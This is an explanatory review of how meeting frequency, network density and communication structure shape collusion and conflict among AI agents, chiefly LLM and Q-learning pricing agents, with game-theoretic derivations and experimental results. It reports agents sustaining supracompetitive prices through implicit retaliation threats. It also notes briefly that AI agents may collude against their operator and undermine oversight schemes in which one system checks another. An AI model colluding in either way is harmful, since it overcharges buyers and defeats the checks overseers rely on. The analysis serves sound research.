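# How interaction frequency and network structure affect collusion and conflict among AI agents

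## What interaction frequency, density and network structure mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. When several agents share a market, platform or workspace, each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. They also depend on how often the same agents meet (interaction frequency), how many others each agent deals with (density), and who can observe or message whom (network structure). These features can make it easier for agents to collude, which means coordinating at someone else's expense. They can also push agents with different goals into conflict, which means a damaging failure to cooperate.

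Pricing software on online marketplaces is a simple first case. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of vendors had already automated their pricing. The software has since become more general. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and prices and can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

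Suppose five sellers, A to E, each run a pricing agent on the same marketplace. A, B and C sell the same kettle. C also competes with D on toasters and with E on lamps. The interaction network links two sellers whenever one's price affects the other's sales, so it has five links (AB, AC, BC, CD and CE).

An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. C has degree 4, A and B have degree 2, and D and E have degree 1. C is a hub, an agent with far more links than most others. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. Five sellers form ten pairs and five of those pairs compete, so the density is 0.5. An agent's clustering is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A's neighbours, B and C, compete with each other, so A's clustering is 1. C's four neighbours form six pairs and only one of those pairs competes, so C's clustering is 1/6.

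Interaction frequency is how often the same agents act toward each other. If agents A and B both sell kettles and reprice every ten minutes, they interact 144 times a day. Adding five more kettle sellers would raise A's degree, the number of agents it interacts with, but wouldn't change how often it interacts with B.

AI agents can react quickly without interacting often with the same partners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) mapped who replied to whom among 5,981 agents in the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents post. Posts that drew any comment typically drew the first within 24 seconds. Yet 93.5% of comments drew no reply, and the 115,031 comments were spread over 70,145 directed links from one agent to another, fewer than two per link. When one agent replied to another, there was only about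 a 20% chance that the other had ever replied back.

Density is also hard to compare between networks of different sizes, because it falls as a network grows unless every agent keeps adding links. Holtz found a density of 0.0020 and an average of 11.7 repliers per agent. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) gives a higher density, 0.011, but a lower average degree, 4.164. These results can both be right, since by the usual formula the second pair of figures implies a network of only about 380 agents. Degree is the better guide to how many others an agent interacts with.

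These numbers may shift as agents replace people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that networks of AI agents may be larger, because software is easy to copy, faster, because agents transmit and act quickly, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. The effect of these changes on outcomes is unsettled. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists the effect of population size and interaction topology among the questions it wants to fund work on.

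### Who affects whom, and who can message whom

The kettle sellers affect each other's sales every ten minutes but may have no way to exchange messages. A second map, the communication network, records which agents can message each other or read each other's messages. Moltbook's reply network is an example. Holtz found that its busiest agents interacted mostly with quiet ones rather than with each other, but this doesn't show which agents' actions harm others.

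El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, held the interaction network fixed and changed only the communication network. Four language-model agents played five rounds of a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player earns 10 if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare whatever the others do, and 0 for hunting the stag if anyone else doesn't. Before acting, each agent sent one word. In the broadcast version every agent saw every word, in the ring each agent saw the words of two neighbours, and in the star a central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's word. When the prompt explained these limits, all four agents chose the stag in 70% of rounds under broadcast, 5% in the ring and 0% in the star. When the experimenters filtered the messages without telling the agents, the rates were 100%, 100% and 80%. The prompts that didn't mention the limits also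 left out the number of players, so knowledge of the limits was not the only thing that changed. But lost messages alone cannot explain the low rates, since agents in the ring missed just as many messages when they weren't told about the limits.

Monitoring, meaning what an agent can observe of the others' past actions and how accurately, is separate from communication and competition. Sellers that never communicate can still read each other's posted prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two language-model sellers with equal access to past prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. When one seller had less access than the other, prices were 7% above that level, although the sellers competed with each other exactly as before.

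### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the pricing game

Most of the theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so two players who consider only the present round both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Cooperating can earn them more if they expect to meet again and give later rounds enough weight. This weight is called the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that also accounts for the chance that there is a next round.

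The repeated pricing game has the same structure with more choices. In the version that Calvano and colleagues made standard, two sellers simultaneously pick a price from a grid of 15, round after round. Seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns $(p_i-c)\,q_i$, where $p_i$ is its price, $c$ its unit cost, $a_i$ the quality of its product, $a_0$ the appeal of not buying and $\mu$ a measure of how different the products seem to buyers. With the usual values ($a_i=2$, $c=1$, $\mu=0.25$, $a_0=0$) the competitive price is about 1.473 and the joint monopoly price about 1.925. The competitive price is the one-round Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price. Anything above it is supracompetitive.

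With those two prices, the formula produces the same dilemma. Two sellers earn 0.337 each at the monopoly price and 0.223 each at the competitive price. If one drops to the competitive price while the other stays at the monopoly price, the first earns 0.368 and the second 0.118. These four payoffs rank in the same order as the dilemma's 5, 3, 1 and 0. The competitive price depends on the goods, however. Bichler and colleagues note that it equals cost when the products are identical and is above cost when buyers see some difference between them.

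### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among groups of agents by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is failure between agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, they fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on a rule of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

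They use "conflict" for any outcome between agents with partly different goals that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection in the table therefore counts as conflict even if no agent is hostile. Exploitation, where a defector gets 5 and a cooperator gets 0, does not count, because every alternative leaves the defector with less. But exploitation often leads to conflict in this sense. In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents often responded to one member's overuse by taking more themselves, and the resource collapsed sooner.

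Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the agreement. The payoff table leaves those people out, so it can't distinguish collusion from harmless cooperation. The cell where both agents get 3 might describe two delivery agents taking turns at a loading bay, or A and B keeping the price of kettles high. A network that helps the delivery agents keep their agreement can also help A and B keep theirs, so evidence that a network structure increases cooperation is not evidence that it is safe.

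Agents can also collude against their operator. Several proposals for AI oversight have one system check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that such schemes rely on the two not cooperating. *Colosseum* (2026) formally defines collusion for agents with a common task. A coalition colludes when its members act as if they give weight to a second objective that belongs to the coalition, though they don't actually compute this weight.

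### Reinforcement learners and language-model agents

Reinforcement learners adjust to payoffs by trial and error. The best-studied kind, the Q-learner, keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each price, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from that price in that situation. After a round in which it chose $a$ in situation $s$, earned $\pi$ and arrived in situation $s'$, it changes a single cell:

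$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the discount factor. If the situation is the pair of prices from the last round, the table has 225 rows, and filling it takes time. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one round every ten minutes, 100,000 rounds last almost two years. Newer methods are quicker, and the learners in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds.

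A language-model agent gets its goal from a written prompt and its history as text. It adapts by reading that text, with no new training between rounds. According to Bichler and colleagues, it differs from a standard learning algorithm mainly in how it treats a rival. The rival affects a standard learner only through the learner's own accumulated profits, whereas a language model can predict how the rival will respond and act on that prediction. For example, it may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects the rival to cut in turn. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents quickly reach supracompetitive prices, partly because of concern about price wars.

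Language-model agents are also sensitive to details that economic theory leaves out. Fish and colleagues shifted prices by changing innocuous-looking phrases in the prompt, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reproduced the effect with another model, though at prices further from the monopoly level. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw a raw record of past prices and set one price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of the past and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. The choice of model matters outside markets as well. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), different models on the same 625-agent grid with the same incentives produced markedly different levels of cooperation. A result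 for one model, prompt and interface therefore may not hold for language-model agents in general.

### Measuring the outcomes

The cooperation rate can be measured in at least two ways. El Mir and colleagues measured both the share of rounds in which the whole group cooperated and the share of individual choices that were cooperative. When one agent promised to hunt the stag but always hunted the hare, the first measure had to be 0% because the whole group could never cooperate. The second measure, taken over the other three agents, was 50%.

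For prices the usual measure is an index,

$$\frac{p-p_N}{p_M-p_N}$$

which is 0 at the competitive price $p_N$ and 1 at the monopoly price $p_M$. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the standard market and got an average of 0.668. That corresponds to a price of about 1.775, or 20% above the competitive one, so a reader should check which figure a study gives before calling its effect large or small. Bichler and colleagues use yet another scale for identical goods, with 0 at cost and 1 at the highest price allowed. The index can also leave its range. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), which compared nine model families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median above 1, while Llama-3.1 8B under one prompt had a median of about −3.1 and priced below cost for most of the time.

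Regret asks how much more an agent could have earned against the prices that its rival actually set. External regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi(p,r_t)-\pi(p_t,r_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's own price and $r_t$ the rival's. This compares the agent's record with the best single fixed price. Swap regret is stricter and allows a separate replacement for each price that the agent used. In a market for identical goods with a grid of prices, as Bichler and colleagues explain, sellers with no swap regret end up at most one grid step of margin above cost, while sellers with no external regret may still sustain high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes proposals to treat low swap regret as the mark of non-collusive pricing. One weakness is plain from the formula, which keeps the rival's prices as they were. A seller that holds its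 price up because a cut would start a price war will show high regret even when its fear is well founded.

Researchers measure conflict by counting retaliation or escalation. El Mir and colleagues recorded how often an agent defected in every remaining round after being betrayed. In the first set of models, Mixtral did so in 13 of 13 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. In simulated international crises, the signs of conflict are arms races and aggressive moves. Hammond and colleagues report both for all five models in one such study.

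A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple bots on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook, a price that a cartel would be unlikely to choose. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners with no memory and no regard for the future held back even more output than those that could remember and punish. The learners without memory could not reward or punish anyone, so their high prices may reflect a failure to learn the best strategy. Economists therefore tend to reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Lawyers have their own tests, so Bichler and colleagues avoid the word.

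The usual test for such a scheme is to force one seller to undercut for one round and watch how the other responds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning switched off, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices later recovered in 1,006. A forced price increase brought the same drop in 960 pairs, so the drop after an undercut is weak evidence of punishment. The one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation against the same partner raised profits by 17.5% on average. High prices survived because the agents had never found that deviation. Frick's newer learners left less to gain from deviating. In 36% of simulations, the punishments they learned made one-round deviations unprofitable, and in the others the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

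The test can also produce false negatives. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learners can hold supracompetitive prices indefinitely without punishment. An investigator who looks only for retaliation would clear them, even though their customers still pay the higher price.

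## Repeated contact and the threat of retaliation

When two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma expect to meet again, each can make its later cooperation depend on what the other does now. A defector may then lose more from the end of that cooperation than it gained by defecting. Whether it does depends on how many meetings remain and how much weight the agents give them, so interaction frequency can affect whether they cooperate.

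### How much patience retaliation requires

Take the payoffs from the earlier table, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 and mutual defection pays 1 each. Suppose both players follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. With a discount factor of $\delta$, a player that keeps cooperating can look forward to

$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

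A player that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $3\ge 5(1-\delta)+\delta$, or

$$\delta\ge\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5$$

The threat is also credible because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect too.

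Deterring a partner takes more patience or a longer relationship when an agent forgives quickly than when it never forgives. If the players return to cooperation after $k$ rounds of mutual defection, a defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the $k$ rounds, so deterrence requires $\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^k\ge1$. One round of punishment is never enough. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, requires at least 0.67, because below that a player gains by alternating defection with cooperation and earning 5 and 0 in turn.

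For sellers, the textbook case has $n$ firms with identical products and identical costs. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they split the monopoly profit $\Pi$ and earn $\Pi/n$ each. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly all of $\Pi$ for one round, after which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. Holding the price up is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta}\ge\Pi,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\delta\ge1-\frac1n$$

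This gives 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. Each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but does not change the profit from undercutting.

The condition is looser when buyers see the products as somewhat different, because a price cut then wins only some of the rivals' customers. In the standard two-seller market from the previous section, a seller deviating for one round from the monopoly price of 1.925 does best by cutting to about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 instead of 0.337. Punishment then reduces its profit to the competitive level of 0.223, so the threshold is about 0.39. Keppo and colleagues prove in a related model that the threshold rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold, so a small overcharge needs less patience than a full monopoly price. Their model can make collusion look easier than it is, because it lets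 a deviating seller move only to the competitive price, which isn't its best option. In the example above, that restriction would lower the threshold to 0.21.

Some cooperative outcomes don't depend on later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) computes the minimum continuation probability (the chance that another round follows) for five games. It finds that no incentive from later rounds is necessary in one of them, the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. More frequent meetings might still help two delivery agents find a fair rota for a loading bay, but neither needs to threaten the other to keep the rota in place.

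### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many strategies for repeated games. The folk theorem, in the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986, describes the payoffs that such strategies can sustain. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. They can do this using only threats that they would actually carry out.

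In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. They can also sustain an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every third round, giving A an average of 3.67 and B an average of 2. B accepts this because the alternative is 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for repetition and three other ways of supporting cooperation. Each of the four allows rational players to reach any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-round game.

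The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. A group of pricing agents with a discount factor of 0.95 might settle on the monopoly price, the competitive price or something in between. The outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other, and for software those expectations come from training, prompts and the first few rounds of play.

In experiments, an agent that defects at every discount factor is consistent with the theory of repeated games, because permanent defection is always an equilibrium. Cooperation when there is no next round contradicts the theory if the agent cares only about the payoffs.

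### From meetings per day to a discount factor

Suppose a relationship between sellers ends at random after one day on average, perhaps because a product is withdrawn or an agent is replaced. If the sellers meet $m$ times a day, the chance that the relationship lasts until the next meeting, $1/m$ of a day later, is $e^{-1/m}$. Interest hardly matters over such short gaps, so this chance is the discount factor. The last column below applies the condition for identical products.

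| Meetings a day | Discount factor | Largest group that can hold the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | none |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2 sellers |
| 5 | 0.82 | 5 sellers |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 sellers |
| 144 | 0.993 | 144 sellers |

Two sellers can collude if they meet at least twice a day, but five sellers, whose threshold is 0.8, need at least five meetings a day. Each additional seller requires about one more daily meeting. More frequent meetings make collusion easier because a seller that undercuts the others gains extra sales for less time before they respond.

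In the last row, the kettle market, agents reprice every ten minutes. At that speed even 144 sellers could meet the condition, so it is not much of an obstacle to five. The outcome is more likely to depend on other problems, such as agreeing on a price without talking, distinguishing a rival's price cut from a fall in demand, or facing a rival whose software reprices faster.

The calculation also assumes that the relationship lasts a fixed time on average, however many times the agents meet. If two agents instead have a fixed number of transactions to complete, completing them faster does not change the discount factor.

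A denser network can make each pair of agents meet less often. An agent that has ten interactions a day with one partner has a discount factor of 0.90 toward that partner. If it spreads those interactions evenly over ten partners, it meets each once a day, and its discount factor toward each drops to 0.37. A busy agent in a dense network may therefore have little to threaten any single partner with. Moltbook had fewer than two comments per link, so direct retaliation could hardly have supported much cooperation there. The trade-off is weaker in a market, because one posted price affects every competitor at once. A new competitor raises the threshold for collusion without making meetings with the others less frequent.

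### Meeting in several markets

Sellers often compete on more than one product. Suppose A and C, which already compete on kettles, also both sell toasters. The interaction network still has a single link between them, but if C cuts its toaster price, A can now retaliate by cutting its kettle price as well as its toaster price.

In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that contact in several markets does not make collusion easier if the markets and the firms are identical and everyone sees every price. A seller that expects punishment in every market has no reason to cheat in only one, so if it cheats at all, it will undercut in all of them at once. With two identical markets, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment both double, so the threshold for collusion stays the same.

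The result changes when the markets differ. Suppose the kettle market has the usual payoffs, with a threshold of 0.5, but a lone defector in the toaster market gets 6 instead of 5, which raises the threshold there to 0.6. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.57 could then collude on kettles but not on toasters. If they treat the two markets as one relationship, a seller who cheats in both gains $2+3=5$ at once and loses $2+2=4$ in every later round. The joint threshold is $5/(5+4)$, or about 0.56, so they can collude on both. The threat of retaliation in the kettle market is stronger than necessary to prevent cheating there, and linking the markets lets the excess help deter cheating on toasters.

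Errors in observation give a second exception. In *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016) study two players in several identical Prisoner's Dilemmas, where each player gets its own unreliable signal of what the other did. They construct a strategy that punishes by defecting in only some of the markets, depending on the pattern of bad signals across markets. With enough markets, it earns more per market than the best strategy from a standard class earns in a single market. They note that no multimarket strategy can do this under perfect observation.

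This matters for AI agents because a general-purpose agent can sell a whole catalogue, whereas older pricing software often treated each product separately. An agent that sees all its products and rivals in one prompt has the information it needs to connect the markets. Separate agents for each product wouldn't have that information unless their operator let them share records. These are inferences from theory, and whether deployed agents do connect markets has to be tested empirically.

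### Patient and impatient pricing agents

The retaliation condition implies that patient pricing agents may sustain high prices but impatient ones can't. Keppo and colleagues tested this prediction with copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, in the standard pricing market.

Each round, the prompt gave an agent its unit cost, its discount factor and the pricing plan it had written in the previous round. It also listed up to 100 past rounds of the agent's own prices, sales and profits, along with its rival's prices. The agents didn't see the demand formula and didn't know how long the game would last. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

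Two patient agents, with a stated discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two myopic agents, with a discount factor of 0, settled at 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. A patient agent paired with a myopic one reached 1.62, which is 10% above the competitive price.

The first two results match the theory well. The mixed pair is harder to explain. A seller with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to fear punishment, so under the retaliation condition the pair shouldn't be able to collude at all. Keppo and colleagues interpret the result as weakened collusion. A simpler explanation is that the patient agent led and the myopic one followed. In this market, a seller's best one-round price rises when its rival's price rises. Under the demand formula, a seller that expected its rival always to choose the best immediate reply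 would charge about 1.64, and the rival would then charge about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues illustrate, the patient agent averaged 1.65, almost exactly what a leader would charge without any threat of retaliation. The myopic agent averaged 1.60, somewhat more than its best reply.

Even the price of 1.80 doesn't prove that the threat of retaliation kept prices high, because the study tested only whether prices were stable and above the competitive level. The agents did often mention avoiding a price war in their written reasons, which fits the theory.

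Another limit is that the study didn't vary how often the agents met. Patient and myopic agents interacted in the same way every round and differed only in the discount factor stated in their prompts. The study therefore shows that this model acts on a statement about how much the future matters. It doesn't show that the model would work out for itself that meeting 144 times a day calls for a higher price than meeting once a day.

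Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model, using five runs per condition. Prices ranked in the same order, but the differences were much larger. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, the mixed pair 36% above it and two myopic agents 29% below it. A profit-maximising seller would choose neither extreme. The patient pair's price of 2.31 is well above the monopoly price, which is the most a profit-maximising cartel would charge. By the demand formula, each seller earned about 0.24 at that price, hardly more than the competitive profit of 0.22 and far less than the 0.34 available at the monopoly price. The myopic pair priced just above cost and earned about 0.02 each. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated patience as a cue to price high and impatience as a cue to price low, and to have gone too far in both directions.

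The instruction not to collude had at least as strong an effect. With it in the prompt, the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents fell to 1.04, a few cents above cost, even though the instruction didn't explain how to avoid collusion.

The type of opponent also mattered. Against a Q-learner that had finished its training, a patient DeepSeek agent never reached a stable price in 1,000 rounds, and prices ended about 2% above the competitive level. When the Q-learner kept learning during the game, prices ended about 8% above that level. For runs without a stable price, the study reports the lowest price in the final round, so the average was probably higher. According to the study, the language model kept trying to signal cooperation through steady prices, but the Q-learner didn't respond. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model did reach a stable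 price, 21% above the competitive level, but they took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two identical copies.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues then added sellers, all of them patient. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They conclude that LLM agents follow the classical rule that collusion is harder with more sellers.

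All of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, but in this market the competitive price falls with each extra seller and the monopoly price rises. The table below recalculates both prices from the demand formula, assuming the other settings stayed the same.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Monopoly price for that number | Rise over two-seller competitive price | Rise over own competitive price |
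|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

The four-seller market, measured against its own benchmark, was as far above the competitive level as the two-seller market. The five sellers never reached a stable price, but they still ended at least 15% above the one-round competitive price. Four and five sellers achieved a smaller share of the possible increase than two did, so adding sellers still had an effect. But the "3%" figure wrongly makes the five-seller market look almost competitive.

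Three sellers charged more than two partly because of the demand formula. A third seller adds a third product, so fewer buyers leave without buying, and the price that maximises joint profit (the monopoly price) rises from 1.925 to 2.00. That accounts for less than half of the increase in the price charged, from 1.80 to 2.00. The rest arises because three sellers reached their monopoly price exactly, while two stopped short of theirs. The roundness of 2.00 may have helped, since agents that can't talk need an obvious price to converge on, and 1.925 is not an obvious choice. One of the three-seller agents justified its choice by saying that 2.00 matched what its competitors charged. Runs with different costs, chosen so that the three-seller monopoly price is no longer round, would test this explanation.

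The retaliation condition can't explain the decline at four and five sellers, because the agents' discount factor of 0.95 was high enough in theory for all these groups to hold the monopoly price. Five sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.8 if their products are identical, and about 0.62 under the demand formula used here, even if a deviating seller chooses its most profitable price.

Coordination is a more likely obstacle. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to reach a stable price, and five sellers still hadn't reached one after 1,000. With five sellers, the agents' stated reasons shifted to uncertainty and fear that someone would undercut them. The measure of stability also becomes stricter as sellers are added, because every pair of prices must stay close together and the number of pairs rises from one with two sellers to ten with five. This alone could explain some of the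 measured difficulty.

For Q-learners, adding sellers enlarges the table that each one needs, from 225 rows with two sellers to 3,375 with three and 759,375 with five, and the learner must visit the rows many times to learn from them. Calvano and colleagues, whose experiments remain the baseline for such learners, also varied the number of sellers and the discount factor. According to Keppo and colleagues, that study found that collusion was robust to changes in the number of firms but faded when all the learners became less patient. The language-model agents seem more sensitive to extra competitors than the Q-learners, though the gap may narrow if the comparison uses the right competitive price for each market size.

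In laboratory experiments cited by Keppo and colleagues, where people chose quantities instead of prices, collusion also became harder as competitors were added.

### Do language models respond to the length of the game?

The pricing experiments set patience with a number in the prompt. Researchers can also change the probability that the game continues, which is closer to changing how often agents interact.

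Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The main tournaments each began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and of two language models. Every player played every other, and successful strategies gained copies over five phases. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% probability of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the models' prompt included this probability. These probabilities correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so grim trigger can support cooperation in the first two tournaments but not in the third.

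| Chance that the match ends after a round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory suggests. Its cooperation fell slightly while the discount factor stayed above 0.5 and collapsed once the factor dropped below that. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when future rounds counted for almost nothing. The number of Gemini agents grew from 2 to 16 over that tournament, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

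Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as doing the exact opposite of Gemini, but its rise in cooperation from 87% to 96% may simply reflect the larger share of opening moves in short matches. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has had any chance to defect. A model that opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later will therefore show a higher cooperation rate in short matches, even if it ignores the ending probability. The results show that GPT-4o mini did not become more cautious, but they are weaker evidence that the shorter game made it more cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

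*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. With the game's payoffs, grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least about 0.54. People cooperated in 9% of choices when there was no next round, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 38% when it was three-quarters. The models' average cooperation rates in the same conditions were 33%, 38% and 38%.

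Individual models varied widely around this average. The reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, whatever the probability of another round, while Claude 3.5 almost always did, even when that probability was 0. Wording also had a large effect. A game that continues with probability 0 is the same as a game that lasts exactly one round, yet the models cooperated 33% of the time under the first description and 16% under the second. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 100% and 37.5%. Mentioning a possible next round seems to have prompted cooperation even when there was no chance of one.

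Other early results are consistent with this. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews studies in which language models cooperated at high rates but barely reacted to the continuation probability, which it calls the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. It also describes GPT-4 as unforgiving after a single defection.

Newer models are more responsive, at least to whether a game is repeated. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 defected consistently in one-round dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. They cooperated somewhat when the game was repeated, but much less when their partners varied. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) provides evidence that the response is graded. It tested discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another and can gossip about each other.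 Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, and the effect was clearest in reasoning models. These agents were protecting their reputation with the whole group, so the result may not apply to retaliation between two fixed partners.

If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they should defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument doesn't apply when the players don't know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages and didn't know when the game would end still cooperated in roughly 90% of choices through round 15. That is consistent with the theory, provided the models believed that more rounds were likely.

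*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models that were told exactly how many rounds they would play. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to 0% in round ten. The drop shows that it took the known endpoint into account. It didn't defect from the start, as backward induction would imply, but doing so would have earned it less against opponents that reward cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in under 3% of choices in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments.

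Fear of punishment can't explain that last figure. But Claude Opus 4.6 did punish others, cooperating after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and less than 5% of their defections. Since the larger models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, part of the decline in its cooperation over the ten rounds was probably retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end. A partner could expect this model to retaliate against a defection, but would still gain by defecting in the last round.

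The newer results also overturn the contrast between companies that the 2025 tournaments suggested. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the decline doesn't hold for every OpenAI model. An operator that replaces a model with its successor could therefore see cooperation among its agents rise or fall sharply, even if the same partners meet as often as before.

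## How noisy information changes the effect of frequent contact

The retaliation condition assumes that an agent sees immediately when its partner cheats. This is nearly true on a marketplace with posted prices. But when sellers compete through private discounts, negotiated contracts or advertising bids, an agent may see little more than its own sales, which fall for many reasons other than cheating. Agents that act on sales figures every hour instead of every day can retaliate sooner, but they also make more mistakes. These mistakes can outweigh the benefit of faster retaliation, in which case more frequent moves make collusion harder.

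### Price wars that start when nobody cheats

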